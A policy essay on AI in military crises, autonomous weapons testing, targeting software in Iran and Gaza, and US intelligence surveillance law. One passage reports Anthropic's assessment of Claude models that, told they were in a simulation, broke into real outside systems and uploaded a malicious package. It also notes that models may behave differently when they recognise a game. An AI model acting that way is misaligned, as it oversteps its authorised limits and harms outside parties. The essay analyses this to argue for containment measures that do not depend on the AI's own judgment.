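In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) thought the alarm over these results was premature. They reran part of Rivera's game with a small model from the French company Mistral, which they expected to be especially hard to restrain. Asking it to think about ways to de-escalate before each move cut its average escalation score by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear attacks, which had been rare to begin with. Lowering the setting that controls how random its answers are cut the score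 by up to 48 per cent. Giving it a 50-word summary of research on escalation cut the score by only 8 per cent.

These small changes have large effects, and any user could make them. But the same sensitivity means a careless or hostile instruction could make a model more aggressive. Elbaum and Panter also tested only one model and did not measure whether the calmer countries achieved their goals. In Payne's open-ended games, opponents learned that GPT-5.2 would not respond to pressure and kept taking territory from it. An adviser that always recommended restraint could weaken deterrence in the same way. Nobody has established how much escalation a good adviser should recommend, so a lower escalation score is not necessarily better.

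### What such games can and cannot show

Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who both study nuclear crises with war games, argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026) that games between models provide data on models, not on people. They explain that armed forces use war games to learn how human players reason under pressure, so replacing the players with models removes what the game was meant to study. This is a strong objection to using Payne's results to predict what presidents would do, but a weaker one to using them to judge AI advisers, since an adviser's behaviour is then exactly what researchers need to know. Payne says in Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that models already advise human strategists.

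A model has nothing at stake in either a game or a real crisis, so the lack of real stakes does not make the games less relevant to AI advice. A more serious problem is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a game. Touchent presented the strike decision as a move in a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch. A military staff's request for a list of options would fall somewhere between the board game and the direct question, and the published experiments do not show which it would resemble more.

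The models' training data may explain part of their behaviour. Panda and Reddie note that the classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and that little has been published on how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence requires it, and keep their doubts for private meetings, which are not in the training data. Touchent suggests that Japanese films and comics about nuclear destruction, such as *Godzilla* and *Barefoot Gen*, could help explain why models show more restraint in Japanese. These explanations are plausible but hard to test, since outsiders cannot inspect the training data. If they are right, the models would behave the same way in a real crisis, so the games' results are no less worrying.

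The lack of a human baseline is harder to overcome. No two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war, and Payne concedes that people's restraint since 1945 may partly reflect luck. Researchers could still have experienced officers play the game with his exact briefings and rules. If most of their games also ended in nuclear strikes, the rules would explain the strikes better than anything peculiar to AI.

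In NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), fifteen NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives played against ChatGPT in the role of Russia. Before each move, the model had to weigh Russia's strategic priorities, institutional pressures and the risk of escalation. Panda and Reddie prefer to keep people as the players and use models to write scenarios, suggest how an adversary might respond and search the notes afterwards. Both approaches keep human judgment in the game, but officers who play against a model are not relying on its advice, so they get no practice in rejecting it.

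### Whether people reject wrong advice

The best evidence on how people treat AI advice in security tasks comes from an experiment on identifying aircraft. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by features such as wing and tail shape, and practised on five pictures. They then saw ten more for 10 or 7 seconds each, with some features partly or fully hidden. After each answer, most received a recommendation from what they believed was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was right.

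People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among those with slightly more and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident. These rates show how much people relied on the AI, not how many errors they made, because changing an answer is a mistake only if the advice is wrong.

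A later experiment measured responses to right and wrong advice separately. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent.

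Those percentages appear to include trials in which the AI was right. In a separate analysis of wrong advice alone, adjusted for differences between the groups, cadets gave in to the advice 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent. Cadets did not spot the error in all of the remaining trials, though, because some would have made the same mistake before seeing the advice.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that distrust of AI was a bigger problem than excessive trust. This conclusion looks shaky. The number of trials matches the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, which would include those where the AI confirmed a correct first answer. Participants who kept that answer would then count as rejecting correct advice. The researchers accept that their measure cannot distinguish distrust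 from confidence in one's first answer.

Distrust of automated systems can be deadly. In 1988 the combat system of the American warship USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew overrode the system and shot the aircraft down.

### What makes people better or worse at checking

Experience appears to help, though it is unclear which kind. The cadets knew more about AI than the public did, had military training and were better at the task from the start. In the statistical analysis, neither knowledge of AI nor skill in the practice rounds explained their advantage. West Point teaches its students to work with AI, but the researchers did not randomly assign that training and do not claim to have proved that it made the difference. The public also took the survey three years before the cadets did, when most people had not yet used a chatbot.

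The cadets did respond sensibly to information about the quality of the advice. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when testing was described as unfinished. Young members of the public responded almost the same way to both descriptions. The cadets' results support giving officers a model's actual error rates on the task at hand, but nobody has measured those rates for nuclear crises. Pranay Vaddi, the former White House official, told ChinaTalk that he and many other nuclear policy specialists struggle to discuss what AI can do in their own field. People with that level of knowledge could be near the peak of Horowitz and Kahn's curve.

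Participants in the 2023 experiment relied on AI slightly more in the harder rounds, by about 3.5 percentage points. Those rounds also had less visible evidence and came last, so it is unclear how much of the increase was due to time pressure. Horowitz and Kahn did not try to measure this because they thought earlier research had already established that time pressure increases reliance on machines. Having ten seconds for one picture is also a different kind of pressure from having 15 minutes for a decision about nuclear war.

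More accurate software can make people worse at catching its remaining errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people missed more errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. After months of correct advice from an AI system, officials could therefore be less likely to question it when it is wrong in a crisis. Trainers could counter this by planting errors in exercises, as a fail-safe review of nuclear warning systems would.

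Explaining an AI's answer does not reliably prevent misplaced trust. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti found that the best designs make users think critically about an answer and check it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A bad explanation might also be persuasive. In the crisis games, GPT-5.2 called a salvo of nuclear strikes "controlled", which a hurried reader could take as evidence that the risk was under control.

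In both aircraft experiments, participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice. Real users may lack this protection, since an officer who opens a ranked list of options may never form a separate opinion. Neither experiment tested what happens when software fails to raise an alarm, or when the advice comes from a language model that can respond with counterarguments.

### What a human in the loop is worth

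A human reviewer stops some mistakes and introduces others. If software makes 100 recommendations and 95 are right, a reviewer who catches 90 per cent of the wrong ones and overrules 5 per cent of the right ones prevents four or five errors and adds about five. The total hardly changes, so the value of the review depends on which errors are worse.

The review is clearly worthwhile for a nuclear launch if the state has a secure second-strike capability, because a delay would then do far less harm than a mistaken launch. In missile defence, review can do more harm than good, since a reviewer who mistakenly overrules a correct alert may let a warhead through. Officers who approve real air strikes weigh different risks, because they can often strike a missed target later but cannot undo the mistaken killing of a civilian.

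These figures apply only if the reviewer can recognise a wrong recommendation. In the aircraft task, reviewers could see the right answer in the picture. Stanislav Petrov had a similar clue in 1983, when the warning showed suspiciously few missiles. A president reading a recommendation to threaten a nuclear strike can check some of the facts behind it, such as whether enemy forces have moved, but not whether the threat would work. The president may be no better than the software at judging that, in which case requiring human approval makes someone accountable but does little to prevent a bad decision.

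A staff with several hours could make the review more useful. Its members could write down their own preferred option first, then ask the model several times and in different words, and show the president how much the answers varied. They could also ask a second model from another company and have someone argue for waiting. These steps would expose advice that depended on a single run or wording, but they would not prove the advice right. Models can agree and still be wrong, as the four models did when they launched an unnecessary strike in every English run.

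With only minutes left, the staff could do almost none of this. If GPT-5.2's behaviour under deadlines is typical, a model may also be most aggressive at that point, when people are least able to correct its advice. A government that wants to rely on human review in a crisis should therefore restrict what the software may recommend at short notice, or limit it to reporting facts that officers can verify.

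Most experiments so far have tested either models on their own or people receiving advice about aircraft. A better test would put serving officers through a simulated nuclear crisis with an AI adviser, plant bad recommendations at known points, and vary how long the officers have to respond. A control group would play without AI. If the assisted officers escalated no more often than the control group and rejected most of the bad recommendations, even under a tight deadline, there would be a good case for using such models as advisers in a real crisis.

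## Whether testing and human judgment can govern AI targeting and autonomous weapons

The Pentagon allows weapons that choose their own targets, relying on testing before use and human judgment over the use of force. These safeguards work best for a weapon with a narrow job in conditions its users can foresee. They are much weaker for software that proposes targets. American forces have already used such software in war, and the main US rules on autonomy do not clearly cover it.

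### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the latest public text of Directive 3000.09, classifies weapons by what an operator must still do once the weapon is active.

- A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. It may find, track and rank possible targets by itself, and steer itself to the one the operator picks.
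- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself, but an operator can stop it "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".
- An autonomous weapon can do the same without a supervisor.

Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb in June 2025 shows how much a semi-autonomous weapon can do on its own. Just Security reports that operators chose the target groups at Russian airfields on their screens, but each drone could adjust its path, rank targets and detonate after losing its radio signal. The directive allows this because the operators had picked particular groups. A type of target, such as a certain model of tank, does not count as a group, so a drone that searches a valley for any tank of that model is autonomous.

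The directive exempts cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles, mines, unguided or manually guided munitions, and autonomous systems that are not weapons. The last exemption matters most for targeting. If a program inside a drone ranks targets, the Pentagon has to test it as part of the weapon. If the same program runs on a server at headquarters and sends its list to a staff officer, it probably falls outside the directive, although its mistakes can kill as many people. Just Security notes that it is also unclear how the directive would classify AI agents that plan and carry out several steps of an operation. CSIS proposes a broader definition of an autonomous weapon that would resolve that uncertainty.

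### The two senior reviews and the waiver

A new autonomous weapon needs approval from three senior officials before full-scale development and again before troops receive it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second.

The first review mostly examines plans. The officials check that the design lets commanders exercise judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. The weapon must be able to finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, and otherwise break off or request operator input. There must also be a test plan and a preliminary legal review.

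The second review requires evidence that testers have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions, including enemy interference, and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. Operators must have adequate training and an interface they can understand. The weapon also needs a full legal review and a system for detecting when changes in its use or surroundings could make it fail.

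All semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from both reviews, as are supervised weapons that protect bases, crewed ships and vehicles, or deployed drones, if they fire at equipment and not people. The exemption for these defensive weapons is sensible because a ship's crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile. Weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as jammers, are also exempt. All of these weapons still need ordinary testing and a legal review.

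The deputy secretary can waive the senior reviews in cases of "urgent military need" at the request of any of the four officials who conduct them. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver, but a waiver does not remove the separate requirements to test the weapon and review its legality.

Outsiders cannot tell how strict the reviews are. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had been reviewed. According to Just Security, there is no known report that the United States has deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, and no known official statement that it hasn't. Congress presumably knows more, because the Pentagon sends it yearly reports on such weapons.

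### What counts as appropriate judgment

The standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" dates from 2012. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither version of the directive makes clear what level is appropriate or who decides. A 2018 US government paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of a single weapon.

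There is good reason for this flexibility, since a gun that shoots down missiles at sea needs less supervision than a drone searching a town. But it leaves the standard vague until senior officials apply it to a particular weapon, which they do in secret.

It also lets officials describe the policy as stricter than it is. In June 2026 a Pentagon official told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". But the directive does not require a human in the loop, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) confirms. The official may have been describing current practice, which commanders can change without amending the directive.

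The Pentagon could make its human-judgment standard testable without defining it the same way for every weapon. Reviewers must already verify before fielding that training and controls "have been demonstrated" to allow judgment, but the directive sets no pass mark. For a supervised drone, testers could plant faults in an exercise and require operators to stop, say, 95 per cent of the wrong attacks in time. The test would also expose automation bias, which reviewers cannot detect from a signed approval form.

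### The rewrite due in September 2026

The update that NSPM-11 required by 3 September 2026 does not appear to be public yet. If the Pentagon has issued it without making it public, the 2023 text is no longer in force, and the defence committees of Congress should have received the contents by early October under the 30-day reporting rule. The committees do not have to publish what they receive.

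White House instructions for the rewrite could support either stricter or looser rules. The update must account for fast-changing AI, ensure "deliberate adoption" and respect the chain of command. It must also fit the memorandum's wider policy, which includes "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The Pentagon could cite that phrase to justify dropping one of the senior reviews, or cite the changing technology to justify extending the directive to planning software.

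Senator Ruben Gallego worried that 90 days was too short. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the new directive would keep autonomous weapons and targeting software from killing American troops. He also warned that an adversary might manipulate a hastily fielded system into causing an incident so that the host country would restrict American bases or overflights. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version of the directive, was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusted the armed forces to put reliability first, and he told Breaking Defense that the Pentagon had already announced an update before Trump ordered one.

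### How many trials it takes

Whatever the new directive requires, even a test record without mistakes can only put an upper limit on a weapon's error rate. If a weapon has a fixed probability *p* of attacking the wrong object in each independent trial, the chance of *n* trials without a mistake is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any value of *p* that would make this result less than 5 per cent likely. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives an upper limit on *p* of about 3/*n*.

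A hundred trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 3 per cent. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, or about 4,700 if the weapon fails once. At 20 trials a day, 3,000 trials would take five months. If each one used up a $50,000 drone, they would cost $150 million.

A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 may still be too high for weapons that armed forces use in large numbers. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, put the American stockpile at about 500,000 drones in November, according to *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon’s Emil Michael Says*, a Wall Street Journal report syndicated in Hindustan Times. Not all of these drones are autonomous, but if each made one autonomous attack, that failure rate would mean about 500 attacks on the wrong target.

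The trials also have to be independent. Suppose testers run 30 scenarios 100 times each, and the weapon's success depends almost entirely on the scenario. Even 3,000 trials without a failure would then amount to only about 30 independent ones, too few to rule out a failure rate of nearly 10 per cent. Testers would learn more by varying the terrain, weather and decoys than by repeating the same attack.

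However, testers can simulate rare events, if the simulator is realistic, and use their knowledge of the weapon's internal design to test components separately. It is much easier to verify a simple switch that disarms a drone outside a set area than to verify the software that recognises vehicles.

Such limits matter a lot because the danger depends on how many chances the weapon has to be wrong. Suppose a drone mistakes a civilian vehicle for a target once in every 1,000 it sees. The chance of a wrong attack is about 0.5 per cent if it passes five civilian vehicles in a desert, and about 39 per cent if it passes 500 in a town. The commander who decides where to launch the drone and how long it may search can therefore affect the risk more than most software improvements would. This is the best argument for the American standard, which places human judgment in that decision. But the standard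 works only if the commander knows the error rate and roughly how many civilians are in the area.

### When conditions change after the test

An enemy will look for situations in which the weapon fails. Suppose that the drone almost never errs in ordinary scenes but picks the wrong target half the time when a tank is draped in farm netting. If 1 per cent of scenes are like this, the overall error rate is about 0.5 per cent. If the enemy notices and puts netting on half its tanks, the rate could rise to 25 per cent. The weapon would be the same, but its test results would be accurate only for the earlier conditions, when netting was rare.

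Engineers can retrain the drone to recognise netting, but the 3,000 clean trials were run on the old software. The directive requires both quick reprogramming and new testing to ensure that changes have not degraded critical safety features. If engineers update a drone every week, testers cannot repeat thousands of live trials, so they have to rerun old cases in simulation, add some live trials of the new behaviour, and accept more uncertainty than they had before the update.

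Test results borrowed from another service may not hold under different conditions. Hegseth's September memorandum on counter-drone equipment requires officials to use another service's existing test results and clearances to speed up approvals for commanders who face the same threat, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. This saves time when the equipment, software and surroundings match, but a jammer that passed its tests in a desert might interfere with hospital equipment in a city.

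A test can also go wrong when an AI model mistakes real systems for simulated ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they did. According to CNN and The Indian Express, Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

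These incidents show why a limit on an autonomous system should not depend on the system correctly judging where it is, though they are not evidence of how often a drone would misidentify a tank. A network with no physical route to the internet would have contained the models regardless of that judgment. The equivalent for a drone is a disarming switch that works independently of the targeting software. The incidents also make the directive's exemption for cyber capabilities look riskier, because the Pentagon could field an autonomous hacking tool without either senior review.

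### Who would do the testing

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation runs the Pentagon's independent testing office. Under the directive, this office develops standards for realistic tests, approves test plans for major weapon programmes, and decides how much retesting a changed weapon needs. It has already lost staff, and the administration has asked Congress to cut its budget by two-thirds. The services can run many tests themselves, but each service wants its weapons to pass. A smaller independent office would have to examine fewer programmes or examine each less closely.

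The offices that promote responsible AI are also weak. According to UA.News' *GAO*, which relays a Defense News report on the October audit, the Pentagon had not completed 29 of the 64 actions in its responsible AI plan by April 2026. The council that coordinates this work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. KJZZ reports that six of the ten project officials the auditors surveyed said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations. Those teams may be better prepared than teams that have not looked for risks.

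The planned Autonomous Warfare Command could change who sets the priorities. Hegseth announced it on 30 September, complaining that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. A four-star officer would lead it. A 30 November memorandum that Vincent obtained gives officials until 7 January to send Trump a nominee.

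The office preparing the command can already influence testing priorities, funding and purchasing, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026). It is also designing a purchasing process that emphasises rapid testing and fielding. Concentrating this work could help, because services that use the same drone could pool their trials instead of each running a few hundred. But an organisation whose success depends on fielding drones quickly has a reason to favour quick tests, which makes a well-staffed independent office more important.

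Greenberg Traurig thinks the president could create the command under existing law but might need Congress to give it the budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants. The November memorandum proposes that, if Congress does not act, Hegseth delegate the authority he already has.

### What Congress might add

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence act for fiscal 2027 would write much of the directive into law and add to it, as Liang describes. It would let the development of lethal autonomous weapons continue, and it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

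| Subject | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Senate committee's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | "Appropriate levels" for weapons | "Appropriate levels" for weapons and for planning attacks with AI |
| Supervision | Required only for some exemptions from senior review | All covered systems must allow it |
| Stopping a system | Clear procedures for deactivating it | A means of intervention or termination, and a fail-safe for manual control |
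| Records | Data sources that relevant staff can audit | The data and logic behind target selection |
| Failures | Monitoring after fielding | A repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses |

The extension to attack planning is the most important change, because it would cover the software that the directive probably leaves out. But NOTUS points out that the draft does not explain what human judgment would look like in attack planning either.

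The supervision requirement could be hard to apply because no supervisor can reach a drone whose radio link the enemy has jammed. If every weapon needed a working link until impact, the draft would forbid the drones that are most useful against a capable enemy. Under a looser reading, a timer or a boundary that ends the attack automatically might be enough. The committee supports autonomous weapons in general, so it probably did not intend the strict reading, but the final text should make that explicit.

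Records and the repository would improve the evidence. Engineers could save the sensor data, the software version and the confidence score, and later replay the decision, even if they cannot extract a readable "logic" from the neural network. Near misses are useful because they are more common than disasters. If operators stop nine out of ten wrong attacks, a repository that includes near misses would accumulate evidence about the software's mistakes ten times as fast as one limited to actual strikes.

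The draft would also have the Pentagon assess whether using AI erodes essential military skills. An officer who has never built a target list by hand may be a poor judge of a list built by software.

The House bill, which defers more to the Pentagon, would require it to update the directive and consider many of the same issues. The Legal 500 reports that staff from the two committees began negotiating a joint text in September and that the committees' four leaders planned to meet in late November. It considers a final act likely, though probably without some partisan House provisions. If Congress does not pass the act by 3 January, both bills expire and Congress must start over, according to Greenberg Traurig.

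### Targeting software in the Iran war

Accounts differ on whether the roughly 1,000 targets that Maven and Claude produced on the first day of the Iran war were only proposed or were attacked. The difference matters because officers may have rejected some of the proposed targets and added others.

A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but the time spent checking each one can't be worked out from that rate alone. A single team working around the clock would have had at most 86 seconds per target, while twenty teams dividing the work would have had almost half an hour. Planners may also have studied many of the sites for years before the war, in which case the software only reordered a list that people had already checked. The Pentagon has not published how many people reviewed the targets, how long they took or what share of the proposals they rejected.

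The worst known error is the strike on the girls' school, which killed more than 100 people, including dozens of children, Hindustan Times reports. The government had not released the findings of its investigation by November, so nobody outside the government could say whether the software warned that its data was old or whether a person looked at a recent image of the building.

Michael declined to comment on the school. He said target development relied less on AI than on intelligence reports, satellite images and other human investigation, and added, "We're not that sophisticated in doing these kinds of things." This is weaker than his earlier claim that specialists draw up target lists "independent of AI", because it implies some reliance on AI. He also insisted on "appropriate human judgment at every level", which repeats the undefined standard.

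To catch an error like the one at the school, testers would have to check the whole process, from the age of the data to the officer's approval, not just the model. The directive requires weapons to be tested in realistic conditions, and the missile that hit the school may well have met every requirement.

### Israeli systems in Gaza

More is known about review times in Gaza, though mostly from anonymous sources. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that scored Gaza's residents on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. The officers said Lavender marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was male. The officers said the army knew from a sample check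 that the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

If that error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Checking that a target was a man would have caught few of these errors, because most men in Gaza did not belong to an armed group. By the officers' account, then, human review could not have been much of a safeguard.

The Israeli military disputed this account. It denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It said its software was a set of tools for analysts, who had to examine each target independently to verify that it met the requirements of the law of war. The two sides could be describing the same database and disagreeing about how carefully people used it. Neither the military's written procedure nor six interviews can establish how careful they were.

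Gospel, another Israeli system, proposes buildings and other sites as targets, rather than people. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that the army had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza and the new system produced 100 in a day. As in Iran, faster target generation does not by itself show that checks became worse, but an army would need far more reviewers to spend as long on each target as before.

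### What an audit could establish

The statistics that make weapons hard to test also make wartime targeting fairly cheap to check. Auditors with security clearances could draw 300 approved targets at random and investigate what was at each site. If they found no mistakes, they could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate was below about 1 per cent. If they found three, the rate would probably lie between 0.2 and 3 per cent. They could publish these numbers without revealing any targets.

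The auditors could also record how long the officer spent on each of the 300 targets, whether the software had proposed it, and whether anyone had raised a doubt. Comparing the software's targets with similar ones that staff had chosen by hand would show whether the software made more mistakes than people do. The audit would depend heavily on whether the armed forces had kept the data that the officer saw at the time. The Senate draft would require such records for the systems it covers, but it would not recover any that were lost in Iran.

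## Whether existing law limits AI in intelligence and surveillance

US law restricts how intelligence agencies obtain some kinds of information more than how they use it. This matters more now that AI can search, translate and combine far more material than analysts could, because an agency can learn things about a person that no single record contains.

### What the agencies use AI for

The Belfer Center's *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (2024) describes software that recognises faces and objects in images, translates foreign languages and looks for staff who might leak secrets. The FBI uses AI to help rank the tips it receives, and the CIA has a chatbot for searching public material. Software can also find patterns across records, such as two phones repeatedly travelling together.

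Drafting intelligence reports is a newer use of AI. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time and had run more than 300 AI projects the year before, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) adds that no one at the agency helped write the report. Ellis expects AI "coworkers" to draft key judgments but promises that they "won't do the thinking for our analysts". Drafting judgments is hard to separate from thinking, because a draft gives the analyst a conclusion to agree with from the start.

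### How an error reaches the president

Suppose an agency intercepts a call in which a foreign officer says his brigade will move to the border if a neighbour's military exercise continues.

1. Translation software drops the condition, so the text reads "the brigade will move to the border".
2. A search tool gives the translation to an analyst who asked about troop movements.
3. A summarising tool combines it with a satellite report of lorries at the brigade's base and describes "preparations to deploy".
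4. A drafting tool writes that deployment is "very likely", and the analyst improves the prose.
5. An editor shortens the item for the president's daily briefing and cuts the mention of a single intercepted call.

If each step were right 98 per cent of the time, about one item in ten would contain an error by the end.

The main safeguard is *ICD 203, Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. Analysts must describe how good their sources are, separate evidence from assumptions, consider other explanations and use a fixed scale for likelihood, on which "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent and "very likely" 80 to 95 per cent. A confidence level describes the quality of the evidence, and analysts may not put it in the same sentence as a likelihood. In the example, the analyst should have written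 that deployment was very likely and then, in a separate sentence, that confidence was low because the judgment relied on one machine-translated call.

ODNI's *ICD 206* requires a numbered citation wherever a judgment depends on a source. A reviewer could follow the citation to the recording and hear the missing "if". But the reviewer would need to speak the language and have time to listen, which is the labour the software was supposed to save.

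A slanted summary is harder to catch. If 14 of 20 reports describe the exercise as routine and six describe it as cover for an attack, a tool that picks out the most striking material might cite only the six, all accurately. The rule about considering other explanations should lead an analyst to the other 14, but an analyst who has read only the summary will not know they exist.

Federal News Network reports that a December 2024 standard sets out how analysts should cite AI-generated material. *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT with New Standard*, a page from the software vendor Babel Street, reproduces an example citation that names the tool and quotes the prompt. Such a citation shows readers that AI was used, but models often answer the same prompt differently, so a reviewer would also need the original output.

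ODNI checks compliance by evaluating hundreds of finished reports and surveying thousands of analysts, according to the U.S. Intelligence Community's official site. These reviews are better at finding recurring problems than at stopping a single bad report before it reaches the president. Ellis wants AI to compare drafts with the standards, which would be quicker. But a model that checks its own drafts may miss its own mistakes, much as a single model used in nuclear warning can misread both satellite and radar data.

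### The agencies' AI rules after June 2026

ODNI's *ICD 505, Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is the common directive on AI for U.S. intelligence agencies. Staff remain accountable for conclusions they reach with AI and must be able to challenge or reject its findings when appropriate. Agencies must audit their systems, list their models in a central registry and tell recipients when AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless secrecy or operations prevent it.

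The directive took its most specific limits from NSM-25 and the accompanying framework, which President Trump cancelled in June 2026. The directive requires agencies' risk rules to include, at a minimum, the framework's precautions and its bans on certain uses. A lawyer could argue that those limits survive because the directive adopted them, or that they lapsed when the documents were cancelled. The question matters most for free public chatbots that an agency has not modified, because the risk rules are the only part of the directive that applies to them.

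ODNI does not appear to have published a replacement. In July 2026, a list kept by the Federation of American Scientists still showed the directive with its January 2025 date. The *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community* also remained on the official website. It helps staff apply six principles, including respect for the law, transparency, objectivity and human-centred use. It consists mostly of questions for staff to consider, so it would be difficult to show that an agency had broken it.

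The ethics guidance has some protection from presidents, though, because a statute requires the director's AI rules to follow it, according to PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies*. The director could still rewrite the guidance. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Jay Clayton, the current director, took over the White House's AI portfolio in October. This makes him responsible for promoting American AI as well as restraining its use by intelligence agencies.

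The directive promised separate guidance on using AI to analyse data about "U.S. persons" (broadly, citizens and permanent residents), but none appears to be public. This gap existed before June. Until the guidance is published, outsiders cannot tell what an analyst may ask a model to infer about an American.

### The main legal limits on surveillance

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and the government usually needs a warrant, for which a judge must find probable cause. For decades, courts held that people lost this protection for information they voluntarily gave to a company, but the Supreme Court has been narrowing that rule. In *Chatrie v. United States* (June 2026), it held that police had conducted a search when they obtained a robbery suspect's phone location history from Google. The police had asked for location data from every phone within 150 metres of a credit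 union around the time of the crime. An earlier case had involved at least seven days of records, but the new ruling has no exception for shorter periods, as Police1's *Supreme Court puts geofence warrants inside the Fourth Amendment* explains.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) governs much of the spying done with the help of American companies. To wiretap someone in the United States as a suspected foreign agent, an agency needs an order from a special court. Section 702 is looser and lets agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026) reports nearly 350,000 such targets a year. When a target writes to an American, the agencies also get the American's side of the conversation, and the FBI can search the collection for the American by name.

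Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but collection under it continues because the special court approves it a year at a time. Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that the current orders last until 17 March 2027.

Executive Order 12333 covers most of the remaining intelligence collection, mainly abroad. Under the order, agencies follow guidelines approved by the attorney general when they collect, keep or share information about Americans, but a president can amend the order without Congress. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts the records agencies can keep about how Americans exercise their First Amendment rights, with an exception for authorised law enforcement.

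According to *Intelligence-community rules for sensitive commercial data*, a policy tracker, intelligence agencies also have a policy that requires them to assess, approve and safeguard the sensitive data they buy and to report on it. The agency gives this approval itself, without a judge.

### A profile of one teacher

Suppose an agency wants to know more about a teacher in Ohio, an American citizen whom nobody suspects of a crime. Each step uses a different kind of data:

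| Step | Does it need a warrant? |
|---|---|
| Buy phone location records from a data broker | Agencies say no; untested since *Chatrie* |
| Match her phone to her home and workplace, and so to her name | No |
| Gather her public social media posts | No |
| Add travel and border records that the government already holds | Generally no |
| Search Section 702 data for her messages to a cousin abroad | Usually no; courts disagree |
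| Have AI join everything and infer her religion, politics and friends | No |
| Make Google hand over her location history | Generally yes, since *Chatrie* |
| Tap her phone | Yes, or an order from the FISA court |

The broker's records may not include her name, but this protects her very little. If 60 phones spend the night in her block of flats and 80 spend weekdays at her school, hers may be the only one that does both. The same records could show that she goes to a mosque on Fridays and attended two protests. Her posts and her cousin's messages would help the software infer why she went.

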